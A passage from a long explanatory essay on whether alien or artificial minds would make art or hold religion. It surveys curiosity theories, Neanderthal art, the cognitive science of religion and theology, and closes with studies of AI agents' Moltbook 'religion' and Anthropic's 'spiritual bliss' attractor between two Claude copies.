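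Schmidhuber's first version, from 1990, rewarded a machine for being wrong about what it would see next. That works badly because noise is always unpredictable, so the machine keeps getting rewarded for watching it. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let a learning program with this kind of reward switch to random channels. The program became much slower to explore the maze. Schmidhuber had already switched in 1991 to rewarding improvement in the machine's predictions. People seem to be guided by improvement too. In 2021 Alexandr Ten and colleagues let volunteers choose among guessing games, one of which was impossible to learn. Their choices depended partly on how much they had recently improved and partly on how often they were right.

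Schmidhuber's theory doesn't clearly explain why people replay songs they know by heart. These songs should still be beautiful but no longer interesting, and only interest brings a reward. Schmidhuber sets aside the pleasure of a song that reminds someone of a first kiss, but that may be a large part of why people love music. The formula also doesn't distinguish art from other patterns that people discover. A passenger who works out that the buses leave every 12 minutes has shortened her description of the timetable, but she probably doesn't think of it as art.

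If the theory is right, works of art would differ greatly between species, since what counts as a new pattern depends on an observer's senses and what it already knows. But making art, and the motive for making it, would both be widespread. Schmidhuber argues that every intelligent system with goals for the future should want to compress its past, because regularities in the past help it predict what comes next.

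### Finding things out without enjoying it

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that any capable mind has to investigate the world, but deny that it has to enjoy doing so. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, they point out that a mind can instead work out the value of information, which is how much better it could expect to do if it knew more. It could calculate this without feeling anything. For example, suppose a patch of discoloured soil has a one in 50 chance of hiding something worth 100, and digging costs 1. Digging is worthwhile because it brings in 2 on average. If the chance were only one in 200, digging would bring in 0.5 on average, which is less than it costs.

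One objection is that we often can't estimate the chances of finding something useful, and curiosity makes us look anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a mind without curiosity could notice how often odd patches of soil had turned out to matter, and adopt a policy of checking them whenever that took little effort. It might even do better than we do. People were happy for a long time with the idea that Thor throws lightning bolts, and students who learn the real explanation are often bored by the mathematics, although it's far more useful.

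Yudkowsky and Soares treat boredom in the same way. A superintelligence that wanted only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every plausible recipe, then make the best one over and over until the end of time. A person would find this unbearable, but the machine wouldn't be making a mistake, and it wouldn't want to give itself a love of novelty. They compare this to offering someone a pill that would make her delighted whenever she opened a car door. She already opens car doors when she needs to, and the pill might leave her opening and closing them all day.

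Schmidhuber concedes that a learning system with unlimited computing time could discover for itself whether curiosity was useful. He wants to build curiosity in because real machines have limited time and may go for long periods without any other reward. This is a good reason for a designer to give a mind a drive to learn, and natural selection could favor one for the same reason, but it doesn't show that every mind would have one.

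Both sides therefore expect other reasoners to explore, and Yudkowsky and Soares have the better argument about motive. But they haven't shown that enjoyment of exploring is rare. Animals evolving on another planet couldn't calculate the value of information until they had brains capable of it, and before then those that liked poking at things would probably have learned more. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly allow that, although a superintelligence would most likely explore by passionless calculation, a machine rewarded early on for exploring might acquire instincts of its own.

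A mind can explore without making art, as a raccoon does when it investigates a sealed bin. Yudkowsky and Soares say one advantage of pure calculation is that it never gets distracted by useless puzzle games. Much art is close to such a game. Someone who arranges tiles into a hidden pattern learns nothing that will help her find food or build a bridge. A mind that explored only to serve other goals, like Alexander's paper-clip machine, would study physics but wouldn't arrange tiles unless it needed the practice.

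### Did Neanderthals make art?

Neanderthals were a separate kind of human, whose ancestors split from ours more than 500,000 years ago. They died out about 40,000 years ago. If they made art, then art doesn't depend on anything that only our species has.

The most impressive known Neanderthal structure is in Bruniquel Cave in south-west France. More than 300 metres from the entrance, where no daylight reaches, the builders broke off about 400 pieces of stalagmite and arranged them in two rings and several heaps, which bear traces of fire. Jacques Jaubert and colleagues dated the structure in 2016 to about 176,500 years ago, when Neanderthals were the only people in Europe. The builders must have planned the work and brought light with them. Nobody knows what the rings were for, and they may have had a ceremonial or a purely practical use.

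Paintings would be clearer evidence, but their age is in dispute. In 2018 Dirk Hoffmann and colleagues studied red paint in three Spanish caves, including a ladder-like shape and the outline of a hand. Water seeping through a cave leaves thin mineral crusts on the walls. A fresh crust contains uranium but almost no thorium, and the uranium slowly turns into thorium, so the proportions of the two show how old the crust is. Any paint underneath must be older. Hoffmann's team found crusts more than 64,000 years old, which is at least 20,000 years older than the first good evidence of modern humans in Spain.

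Randall White and more than 40 other researchers objected that some of the crusts may not have covered the paint. Water can also wash uranium out of a crust and leave the thorium, which makes the crust look older than it is. In 2020, Edwige Pons-Branchu and colleagues found signs of this in Nerja, another Spanish cave. Hoffmann's team replied that they had sampled several layers of the same crusts, and the deeper layers were older, as they should be. Uranium loss would probably have upset that order.

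Later finds have made it more likely that Neanderthals made marks on purpose, without settling the dates of the paintings. In 2021 Africa Pitarch Martí and colleagues showed that people had applied the red colour in Ardales, one of the three caves, more than once. This doesn't show who those people were. At La Roche-Cotard in France, someone drew lines with their fingers in the soft cave wall. Jean-Claude Marquet and colleagues found in 2023 that mud had sealed the cave about 57,000 years ago, well before modern humans are thought to have settled there. Their argument doesn't depend on dating crusts. In 2025 Francesco d'Errico and colleagues described a piece of ochre from a Neanderthal site in Crimea that someone had used like a crayon and resharpened, although we don't know what they drew on.

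The oldest known art attributed to modern humans is now also older than previously thought. In January 2026, a team working on an island off Sulawesi, in Indonesia, reported that a hand stencil there was at least 67,800 years old, about the same age Hoffmann gave for the one in Spain. The team thinks modern humans made it.

The finger lines are good evidence that Neanderthals marked walls for no obvious practical reason. Nobody has found a Neanderthal picture of an animal, and it's still uncertain whether Neanderthals made the hand stencil. But even a firm date for the stencil wouldn't tell us much about aliens. Neanderthals had hands and brains much like ours, raised helpless babies and lived in groups, so every theory in the table would lead us to expect some art from them. They also inherited most of these features from the same ancestors as we did, so any likeness between their art and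 ours is largely due to shared ancestry.

### Art as something between people

Nobody would have called the red shapes at Ardales art if they had been natural stains, even if they had looked the same. Aaron Hertzmann, a computer graphics researcher, generalizes this point in *Can Computers Create Art?* (2018). He argues that art is an interaction between social agents, meaning people or other beings whom we treat as having feelings and moral status. A vending machine that dispenses chocolates isn't giving anyone a present. Similarly, Hertzmann thinks a program that produces a beautiful image is a tool, and the person who uses it is the artist. On this view, images that AI systems make in a loop, with nobody choosing or looking at them, would not be art.

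The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang reaches a similar conclusion in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024). He thinks art comes from making a great many choices. The writer of a 10,000-word story makes about 10,000, while someone who types a 100-word prompt makes about 100 and leaves the rest to the machine. Chiang also thinks that using language requires an intention to communicate. A dog or a baby too young to talk can show that it's happy to see you, but he thinks a chatbot that prints "I'm happy to see you" doesn't intend to communicate anything.

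Chiang's point about choices is weaker than his point about intention. A photographer may make only a few choices before pressing the shutter, and a program could make thousands without meaning anything by them. But his point about intention relies on the claim that current machines feel and want nothing, which he doesn't prove.

Neither argument requires an artist to be human. An alien that composed something for other aliens to hear would count as an artist, however strange the piece sounded to us. Hertzmann accepts that a machine could too if we came to regard it as a person, but he warns that people readily imagine feelings in machines that have none. If he is right, whether another reasoner makes art depends more on having someone to make it for than on intelligence.

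One objection is that this settles the matter by definition. The solitary ocean in *Solaris* might arrange its waves into patterns for its own pleasure, and refusing to call those patterns art would teach us nothing about the ocean. Hertzmann could reply that even the woman on the desert island grew up among other people and may imagine showing them her cup, while the ocean has never had anyone to imagine as an audience. Schmidhuber would still call the ocean an artist, as long as it was learning something from the waves.

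## Religion: what cognitive science and theology predict for other minds

Another kind of mind might have one part of religion and lack the rest. A solitary thinking ocean, for example, could wonder why anything exists but would have nobody to pray with. Human religion usually combines conclusions about ultimate reality, felt experiences, rituals, and institutions that people belong to, but people can have any of these without the others. An eighteenth-century deist might conclude that there is a creator and never pray. Xunzi, a Confucian philosopher of the third century BCE, approved of the sacrifice for rain but thought that it would have rained anyway. About seven in ten Danes belong to the national church, though far fewer go to its services.

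### Seeing someone who isn't there

In 1980 the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie proposed that religion grows out of our tendency to see signs of people where there are none. Other people matter so much to us, he argued, that we see faces in clouds, and our ancestors took thunder for the anger of somebody powerful. In 2000 the psychologist Justin Barrett extended the idea from people to agents, meaning anything that acts on purpose. He suggested that humans have a "hyperactive agency detection device", which leads us to take a snapping twig as a sign that an agent is nearby. If so, belief in spirits is a by-product of a system for avoiding predators.

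As *Religion and Morality* explains, the theory relies on some mistakes being more harmful than others. Suppose that running away does 1 unit of harm and failing to run from a leopard does 100. Running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a leopard is above one in 100, so an animal that runs when the chance is only slightly higher than that will nearly always run from nothing. The same would be true of a nonhuman mind, such as a robot that leopards could damage. But the calculation determines only when to run. Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson pointed out in 2010 that a creature can act cautiously without holding a false belief, much as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Many kinds of mind might therefore run from rustling bushes without needing to believe in invisible beings.

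Experiments have given Barrett's theory little support. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019), in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, tried to frighten 233 people with nasty pictures, horror music or a dark basement in virtual reality. Depending on the experiment, participants had to spot a walking figure among moving dots, hear a human voice in noise, or judge whether shapes were moving on purpose. The threats didn't make participants detect more agents that weren't there. In every experiment except the one with shapes, people leaned towards answering that nobody was there. Horror music is much less frightening than a real predator, so real danger might still have the effect Barrett expects.

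Expectations seem to matter more than fear. In *I see moving people*, Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026) told some of their 74 participants that 75% of the displays would contain a walking figure, and told the others 25%. The actual proportion was 50%. People who expected more walkers reported more, especially when the display was hard to make out. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* describes earlier studies in which believers in the supernatural were more likely to see a figure that wasn't there, and expectation could explain that result. Someone who already believes in ghosts may see one in a misty churchyard, but this doesn't explain why anyone first believed in ghosts.

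*Linking Agent Detection of Invisible Presences to the Self* argues that people feel an unseen presence when their brain receives conflicting signals about their own body and attributes some of them to somebody else. In 2014 Olaf Blanke and colleagues had blindfolded volunteers move a device with their hands while a robot behind them made the same movements against their backs. When the robot lagged by half a second, some volunteers felt that someone was standing behind them. A mind without a body couldn't make this mistake, though a robot that kept track of its own movements might make a similar one.

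### Gods as explanations

Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, think researchers should give up on agency detection as an explanation for belief in gods. People see faces in objects, but the brain corrects the error in about a quarter of a second. Most gods also have no body that anyone could think they saw in a moving branch. Willard and Russell-Wilks propose that people turn to gods when something important happens and simpler causes don't explain it. Human wishes and feelings are the causes people know best, so they explain a terrible storm as the work of someone angry. This explanation also gives them something to do, because they can try to calm an angry being.

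One of their examples comes from the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who lived among the Azande of Central Africa in the 1920s. When a granary collapsed on some people, the Azande knew that termites had eaten through its supports. They blamed witchcraft because termites didn't explain why it fell at that moment on those people.

This theory makes religion look more convergent than Barrett's does, because any reasoner might face important events that it can't explain. Some of the resulting errors might be convergent too. A learner limited to a few trials will sometimes connect an action with a reward that followed by chance. B. F. Skinner reported in 1948 that pigeons fed at regular intervals kept repeating whatever they had been doing when the food arrived, such as turning in circles. Later researchers thought that some of this was normal behavior for hungry pigeons, but the argument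 about learning doesn't depend on Skinner's result.

To blame a god, a reasoner must both want an explanation and be used to thinking of minds as causes, as social animals are. An intelligence that had dealt mostly with machinery might assume, probably correctly, that a storm had some hidden mechanism. Better knowledge also leaves less for gods to explain. Willard and Russell-Wilks mention that rainmaking rituals in China declined because people had adopted a scientific account of rain, although no one had shown that the rituals failed. Science is less help with the Azande's question, "Why these people?", but another reasoner might think a coincidence needs no further explanation.

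### Gods that are easy to remember

People invent far more supernatural beings than they worship. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer argues in *Religion Explained* (2001) that the successful ones break one or two of our basic assumptions and keep the rest. A ghost can pass through walls, but it remembers insults and wants revenge as a person would, so people can work out what it might do. Boyer gives a god that exists only on Wednesdays as an example of one that wouldn't catch on.

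To test this, Barrett and Melanie Nyhof gave people a story about an ambassador visiting a museum on another planet. Some exhibits were ordinary, some were odd, and some broke a basic assumption about what such a thing can do. The readers retold the story from memory, and other people read and retold their versions. The impossible exhibits survived the retellings better than the ordinary or odd ones. Boyer and Charles Ramble found a similar advantage in France, Gabon and Nepal.

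Later results are less favourable. *The Memorability of Supernatural Concepts* reports three experiments in which people remembered an idea better if it involved morality or related to fears, such as the fear of death, while slight impossibility by itself made no clear difference. Other researchers have found that people remember an "illiterate teacher", which is merely surprising, better than a "melting teacher", which is impossible. *Contextualizing counterintuitiveness* argues that whether an idea is memorable depends on context and on what the listener already knows. A talking fox, for example, would be startling in a news report but not in a fable.

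If memorability comes from surprise, it probably isn't unique to humans. A mind with limited memory benefits from storing what it couldn't have guessed, as long as it can connect the new information to something it knows. This resembles Schmidhuber's reason for thinking that any curious mind would enjoy new patterns. But different minds would find different things surprising. A species whose members routinely shared memories would hardly be surprised by a god who knew their thoughts, and a machine with a complete record of its past wouldn't need a story to be surprising in order to remember it.

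A being can be memorable and still have no worshippers. Mickey Mouse, a talking mouse, is one example. Will Gervais and Joseph Henrich call a related difficulty the Zeus problem. People today can know every story the ancient Greeks told about Zeus and still not be tempted to believe in him. Henrich argues that people come to believe in a god when they see others make sacrifices for it.

### What nineteenth-century communes show about sacrifice

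The anthropologist Richard Sosis (2004), in *The Adaptive Value of Religious Ritual*, recalls visiting the Western Wall in Jerusalem at 15 and seeing men pray in long black coats and fur hats in the summer heat. He came to think that such discomfort can help a group cooperate. Everyone in a group gains if all its members work hard, but each is tempted to leave the work to others, so a promise to cooperate isn't very credible. A demanding ritual can be a costly signal, like the displays in the courtship theory, but it signals loyalty. Sosis and Alcorta, in *Signaling, Solidarity, and the Sacred*, add that the ritual needn't actually be easier for believers than for others. Someone who expects a reward in heaven will think a long fast worthwhile, while someone who only wants to take advantage of the group probably won't.

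Communes are a good place to test this, because they collapse if people stop working. Sosis studied 200 nineteenth-century American communes and found that secular ones were up to four times as likely as religious ones to break up in any given year. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) compared the demands that 83 communes made on their members, such as giving up certain foods or possessions. Religious communes that demanded more tended to last longer, but secular ones did not.

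This last result doesn't fit the theory well, because a sacrifice should show commitment whether or not a god requires it. Sosis suggests that people accept hardship more readily when they regard it as sacred. Members can ask whether a secular rule is worth the trouble, but nobody can check whether God forbids coffee. It's also possible that strict religious communes lasted because they attracted people who were already devoted.

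Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, found no such advantage in recent times. They cite an older count of 143 communes in which 63% of the religious ones lasted ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones. But when they followed 454 American communes from 1995 to 2000, size, age and owning the land affected survival, while religion had no significant direct effect. Their data cover only five years and leave out monasteries and the Hutterites, a strict Christian group whose members share their property, so they aren't a close test of Sosis's theory. Still, the results suggest that some of religion's apparent benefit in simpler studies may have come from other advantages.

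Sosis also ran an experiment on Israeli kibbutzim, communities whose members traditionally share their income. Two anonymous members of the same kibbutz each decided how much to take from a shared 100 shekels. If they asked for more than 100 in total, both got nothing. Otherwise, the money they left grew by half and they split it. In religious kibbutzim, men who prayed together every day took the least. Women there, who don't have the same duty to pray in public, didn't show this pattern. Since the men and women presumably shared most of their beliefs, this suggests that cooperation was linked to praying together rather than to belief alone.

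Any group of reasoners with partly separate interests would have to decide whom to trust. Rituals could help members show their commitment, but the rituals would depend on what the members found hard to give up. Fasting, for example, shows commitment only in those who get hungry. Some reasoners might also have a better method than ritual. Two programs that could reliably read each other's code would not need to fast to establish trust, just as Bostrom's auditors could make artistic displays unnecessary.

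### Gods who watch strangers

Small groups can often manage without a watchful god because everyone knows who cheats. The psychologist Ara Norenzayan argues in *Big Gods* (2013) that moralising gods, who punish people for wronging each other, helped strangers cooperate and so allowed societies to grow. Sosis and Alcorta cite studies in which larger societies were more likely to have such gods. Societies short of water were also more likely to have them, as were societies with large inequalities, which might mean that rulers found the gods useful. None of these comparisons shows whether the gods or the large societies came first.

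In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues reported in *Nature* that moralising gods usually appeared only after a society had passed about a million people. They used a database of 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. Bret Beheim and colleagues then found that historians had no information about moralising gods for about 60% of the entries, and that the analysis had counted these as cases where there were none. Small early societies mostly had no writing, so this almost guaranteed that the gods would seem to arrive late. When Beheim's team removed the assumption, the gods appeared before the large societies, but the team warned that the data were too poor to establish either order.

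Whitehouse's team retracted the paper in 2021. After adding more data and changing the method, they again concluded that moralising gods tend to follow the growth of societies. A related analysis led by Peter Turchin found that neither seems to cause the other, and suggested that warfare, supported by plentiful resources, had encouraged both.

Belief in a watchful god might still affect how people treat strangers, whichever came first. In 2016 Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues asked 591 people in eight communities to divide 30 coins between two cups. In one version, the coins in one cup went to the player and those in the other went to a distant stranger of the same religion. For each coin, players silently picked a cup and rolled a die, and the roll determined whether they should use that cup or the other one. Nobody else could know if they cheated. People who thought their god knew more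 and punished more gave more coins to the stranger. This is only a correlation, but it's what Norenzayan's theory predicts.

The problem of trusting strangers doesn't depend on having a human body. Reasoners that met only a few others would rarely face it, and those that met many could use courts, cameras or shared records instead of gods. Norenzayan thinks the Scandinavian countries have largely done this. His theory therefore gives some reason to expect institutions that discourage cheating in any large society of individuals, but much less reason to expect gods.

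### Could a robot be religious?

Dorobantu, a theologian in Amsterdam, brings these questions together in *Could Robots Become Religious?* (2024). He thinks theology is more open to religious robots than evolutionary accounts are.

His evolutionary argument relies on Robin Dunbar, the anthropologist who compared singing with grooming. Dunbar thinks religion developed in two layers. The older, shamanic layer consists mainly of rituals in which hunter-gatherers dance, sing and sometimes enter trances together. Moving in time with others releases endorphins, the brain's own painkillers, which make people feel calm and close to one another. The doctrinal layer, with its creeds and named gods, came much later, when farming brought people together in large settlements. A person can keep track of only about 150 others, but shared beliefs let people trust strangers, and festivals eased the strain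 of living in crowds. The doctrinal layer never replaced the shamanic one, and Dunbar thinks doctrinal religions probably wouldn't exist without the feelings that ritual produces.

Dorobantu concludes that people who imagine religious robots usually make the mistake of treating religion as mainly an intellectual matter. Isaac Asimov did this in his story *Reason* (1941), in which a robot can't believe that creatures as feeble as humans made it and decides that it serves the space station's energy converter. Real robots would have no endorphins, and no reason to think they could trust only 150 others. A chatbot can already produce religious doctrine on request, but it would lack the layers of religion beneath doctrine.

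The other mistake is to assume that intelligent robots would have human worries. Even a conscious robot might have very different senses, such as detecting people by disturbances in Wi-Fi signals. It might think 10,000 times faster than we do, so that watching us would be like watching a garden grow. It might also have complete access to its own workings. Dorobantu suspects that people are restless and look for meaning partly because they don't know themselves well, and a robot that knew itself completely might not feel that need.

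His point about self-knowledge is probably the weakest. Researchers needed careful experiments to discover how a tiny network adds hours on a clock, and the network had no description of its own method. A much larger network could easily understand itself as poorly as we understand ourselves. If so, Bakker's argument that aliens would share our confusions about the mind might apply to machines too.

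Theology gives a different answer because it doesn't trace religion only to believers' needs. In Jewish and Christian tradition, God seeks a relationship with humans. Dorobantu reasons that God presumably does so because humans are capable of one, and so God might approach any other creature that is capable of one too. Such a creature would need to be conscious, and intelligent enough to understand another's point of view. It might also need to be vulnerable or mortal, since a being that lacked nothing might not look for anyone else. A creature could meet these conditions without having human ancestors. In 2014 Pope Francis suggested that if a Martian asked for baptism, the Church shouldn't refuse. Dorobantu thinks the same attitude could extend to robots, though he would want to check that the robot or Martian was sincere.

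Sincere religion may not need the bodily layer, though there is some evidence that the body's chemistry matters in humans. In 2020 Sarah Charles and colleagues, including Dunbar, found that people felt less bonded by a group ritual after taking naltrexone, a drug that blocks the effects of endorphins. But doctors also prescribe naltrexone for alcohol dependence, and Christians who take it are still Christians, as are those who are paralysed and can't sing or dance. Dorobantu could reply that these people still have human feelings and probably learned their religion partly through earlier rituals. That is fair, but it shows how humans come to care about God. Other creatures might come to care in another way, so endorphins may be part of how religion works in humans without being essential to religion.

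Christian tradition has an example of worship without bodies. Thomas Aquinas, the leading theologian of medieval Europe, held that angels have no bodies, and angels are supposed to worship God better than humans do. Whether or not angels exist, Christians evidently don't find bodiless worship contradictory.

Dorobantu allows for some of this. He calls his conclusion tentative, limits it to religion very similar to ours, and says that machines might reach an equally authentic kind by a route we can't imagine. With that qualification, he has a good case that a machine wouldn't share the human motive for religion, but he hasn't shown that it would need endorphins to have a motive of its own. If a robot kept a vow that required sacrifice when nobody had asked it to and nobody was watching, we would have some reason to take its faith seriously, even though it had no endorphins.

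### If there is a God

All the theories so far explain religion without asking whether any of it is true. If God exists, other minds might find out in the way they might find out about prime numbers. Gottfried Leibniz gave an argument around 1700 that doesn't mention human beings:

- Some things exist that might not have existed, such as the Earth and the stars.
- Everything that exists has a sufficient reason for existing.
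- The reason for all such things together can't be another thing of the same kind, because it would need a reason too.
- So something exists that couldn't have failed to exist.

If this argument is sound, meaning that it is valid and its premises are true, any competent reasoner could accept it. But a competent reasoner could also doubt the second premise, as Bertrand Russell did in a 1948 radio debate with the Jesuit Frederick Copleston, when he said that the universe is just there. A scientist can always look for a cause without assuming that there is one to find. As with the sizes of infinite collections, reasoners may agree on what follows from a premise and still not adopt it. The conclusion also falls far short of establishing the God of any religion, since the necessary thing need not think or care.

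The history of arguments for a creator gives some evidence of convergence. Muslim, Jewish and Christian philosophers all argued from the world to a creator in the Middle Ages, but they had all read Aristotle, so much of the similarity comes from a shared source. India is a better case. Around 1000 CE, Udayana, a philosopher of the Nyaya school, argued that the world is made of parts, like a pot, and that things made of parts need an intelligent maker. His Buddhist opponents replied that we have seen potters make pots but have never seen anyone make a mountain. David Hume made a similar objection to European arguments from design in the eighteenth century. Both the argument and the objection therefore seem fairly easy to think of.

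Philosophers still disagree about whether God exists. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about two-thirds accepted or leaned towards atheism and about a fifth towards theism. Specialists in the philosophy of religion are much more likely to believe in God, though many may have chosen the subject because they already did. A sound argument could still be hard to recognise, but this disagreement doesn't suggest that intelligence alone is enough to settle the question.

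Even a reasoner that accepted God's existence might not act on that belief. According to the New Testament's Letter of James, demons believe in God too. A theist could answer that whoever understands what God is will see that he deserves love and gratitude. This assumes that recognising a reason to love someone is enough to produce love, which is false if the orthogonality thesis is right. A machine that wanted only paper clips could then know that God exists and deserves love, and still want only paper clips.

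A mind that wanted only paper clips might still pray if it thought prayer would get it more of them. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that it's prudent to live as a believer, because the possible reward is infinite and the believer gives up little. If that is right, many reasoners would have an instrumental reason to worship, whatever they ultimately wanted, though their motive would differ from the usual human one. But Pascal's argument doesn't establish which god to worship, and a god might well punish those who worship only for gain.

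### Revelation on other planets

A God who wanted other minds to know him wouldn't have to wait for them to find a proof. If he revealed himself to humans and to some distant species, they could converge on the same religion without copying it from each other or sharing ancestors, bodies or interests.

Aliens would be less likely to arrive at some doctrines than others. A philosopher on another planet might infer that there is one God, but couldn't work out from first principles that Jesus was born in Judaea. Thomas Paine objected to Christianity in *The Age of Reason* (1794) on the grounds that either God had neglected every world but ours, or his son had to go from planet to planet, dying each time. Aquinas had already argued that God could take on a created nature more than once. C. S. Lewis suggested in an essay on space travel that other species might never have sinned and so might not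 need saving. If so, aliens could have a different religious story and different rituals from ours even if Christianity were true.

Human believers already adapt rituals that refer to particular places. When a Malaysian astronaut went to the International Space Station in 2007, religious authorities advised him to pray facing Mecca if possible, otherwise towards the Earth, and failing that in whatever direction he could manage.

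### Does evolution explain belief away?

The theories of Guthrie, Barrett and Norenzayan suggest an objection to religious belief. If people would believe in gods whether or not any existed, then their belief is no evidence for gods. Arithmetic is less open to this objection, because ancestors who counted lions correctly were more likely to survive, whereas a false belief in a watchful god could have helped people cooperate just as well as a true one.

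Barrett, who is a Christian, rejects the objection. He says psychologists might one day explain why he believes his wife loves him, but that wouldn't be a reason to stop believing it. God could also have used evolution to give people minds that find belief natural. Barrett is right that explaining a belief doesn't refute it. But he has other evidence of his wife's love, such as what she says and does, and a debunker will ask what the equivalent is for God.

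The philosopher Alvin Plantinga answers that believers may not need such evidence. In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), he takes up John Calvin's idea that humans have a sense of the divine, which produces belief in God as directly as eyesight produces belief in trees. Plantinga argues that if God exists, he probably gave us such a sense, and belief that comes from it can count as knowledge. A critic therefore can't show that the belief is unreliable without first giving a reason to think God doesn't exist. Most of the world's supernatural beings are a problem for this view, since people have been just as sure of ancestral ghosts and Zeus. Plantinga says sin has damaged the sense of the divine, but that could explain almost any pattern of belief.

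He also turns the objection around by asking why, if evolution rewards useful behaviour and no God guided it, we should trust any of our beliefs, including our belief in evolution. Nagel's defence of logic began from a similar worry. The usual reply is that false beliefs about ordinary things tend to harm an animal eventually. A man who ran from tigers because he thought they were starting a race would survive the tigers, but he would probably make a fatal mistake elsewhere. Beliefs about invisible beings are rarely tested in this way.

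Debunking religious belief by explaining where it comes from requires a correct account of its origins. The evidence for hyperactive agency detection is thin, and researchers still dispute whether watchful gods helped societies grow. If Willard and Russell-Wilks are right, gods began as attempts to explain things, and we should judge them as we judge other explanations. That standard doesn't help the theist much, because storms and diseases turned out to have physical causes. But physics explains how one state of the universe leads to another and may not explain why there is a universe, so Leibniz's question remains open.

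Other minds could in principle provide new evidence. If several species that had never needed to fear predators or trust strangers each concluded that there is one creator, the usual evolutionary explanations wouldn't apply to them, and theists could reasonably take some encouragement. AI agents have already produced what look like religions, but they learned from human writing, so they can't provide that evidence. If we met many alien species and none had any idea of God, Plantinga could say that God gave the sense of the divine only to us, but he would then have to explain why a God who wanted to be known gave it to so few.

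## What AI systems trained on human work produce when left to themselves

Language models have learned from a great deal of human writing about religion, art and mathematics, so it's no surprise that they can produce some on request. What they do when nobody asks for anything in particular is more interesting. Several records of this behavior now exist, though people usually influenced it more than the headlines suggested.

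### A lobster religion

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a social network for AI agents, programs in which a language model acts on someone's behalf with little supervision. People could read the site, but only their agents could officially post. By the next evening, one account had announced a religion called Crustafarianism.

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) counted 27,269 agents over nine days. They wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments in 3,790 communities, 50 of them related to religion. One religion, Crustafarianism, had a deity called Lorb the Lobster God, five tenets, and a doctrine that compared consciousness to moulting. It also had a kind of afterlife, in which an agent's memory survives through backups of SOUL.md, the file that describes its personality.

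The main Crustafarian community had 153 posts, about one in 900, and 51 subscribers, fewer than one agent in 500. Zhang's team found 19,988 mentions of religion across the site, but they searched for keywords, which would count jokes about the lobster god as well as prayers to it. Nearly half of all the communities went inactive within an hour of their creation, and only 0.09% of comments were more than one reply deep.

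Zhang and colleagues describe the religion as emerging organically, but they leave open whether the agents shared any beliefs or only reproduced patterns from their training data. The religion's content suggests that they only reproduced patterns. The agents ran on software called OpenClaw, previously Moltbot, whose mascot is a lobster. The founding post offered places for prophets in a church. The agents, or their owners, had combined a familiar kind of human religion with the software's branding.

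### Who was posting?

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled them. Journalists found a flaw that let people post as any agent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to separate what people had prompted from what the agents had done by themselves.

OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to look at the site and decide whether to post. The agent's owner can also tell it to post at any time. Li therefore expected agents acting alone to post more regularly than agents whose owners interfered. Li scored each account by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts, which shows how much they vary, by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. If the gaps are 1, 1 and 10 hours, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is about 4.2,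 so the score is about 1.1.

Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, 26.5% scored below 0.5 and 36.8% scored above 1. The account that announced Crustafarianism scored above 2. Li traced five other themes that had made Moltbook famous, such as claims of consciousness and anti-human manifestos, to the first account that posted about each. Of the six accounts, including the Crustafarianism one, three had irregular timing, one was in between, and two had posted too little to classify.

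Li used a security breach that took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, until 3 February, as a further test. Owners had to log their agents in again afterwards, and Li expected people who were actively steering their agents to notice first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

The shutdown itself could have produced some of the irregularity, so this confirmation may not be as strong as it looks. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours, ten times before the shutdown and ten times after it, with a 48-hour gap in between. It would score about 1.6 and count as irregular, although nobody had interfered with it. Accounts that came back quickly are especially likely to have posts on both sides of the gap. The comparison is therefore convincing only if the calculation leaves out the time offline.

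Other evidence supports Li's general conclusion. Owners with no Twitter followers, who may have been using throwaway accounts, controlled 18.3% of the most regular agents and 28.5% of the most irregular ones. Zhang's team found that activity peaked during working hours in North America and Europe, and took this as a sign that people were running most agents interactively. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because although software can run at any hour, even an autonomous agent on someone's laptop stops when the owner closes the lid.

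Even perfect timing data would show only when a person intervened, not what that person asked for. Someone who told an agent to post something funny would leave the same trace as someone who dictated a creed. An owner could write "start a religion" in the agent's personality file and never intervene again, and the agent would then post at regular intervals. Li thinks the deliberate absurdity of the founding post suggests a human author, but language models readily write absurd humour.

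We therefore have good reason to doubt that Crustafarianism began without human help, though nobody has shown that a person wrote it. Agents also gave up nothing to subscribe, so the religion had none of the sacrifices that Sosis and Henrich think make human faith credible to others.

### Two copies of Claude

In a simpler experiment, nobody could introduce a creed. The AI company Anthropic connected two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". Anthropic described the results in May 2025 in the model's system card, a report released with a new model.

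The two copies quickly began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness. Many included Sanskrit, emoji or blank space that stood for silence, and one contained 2,725 spiral emoji. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and "eternal" appeared in all but one.

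Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points. The company said it hadn't intentionally trained Claude to do this. Claude also reached the state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, some of which gave it a harmful task.

Anthropic reports that 90–100% of the conversations turned to consciousness and similar questions, but says only that "most" reached the spiritual themes. People often overstate how regularly the conversations ended this way. The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, for example, puts the whole progression at about 100%.

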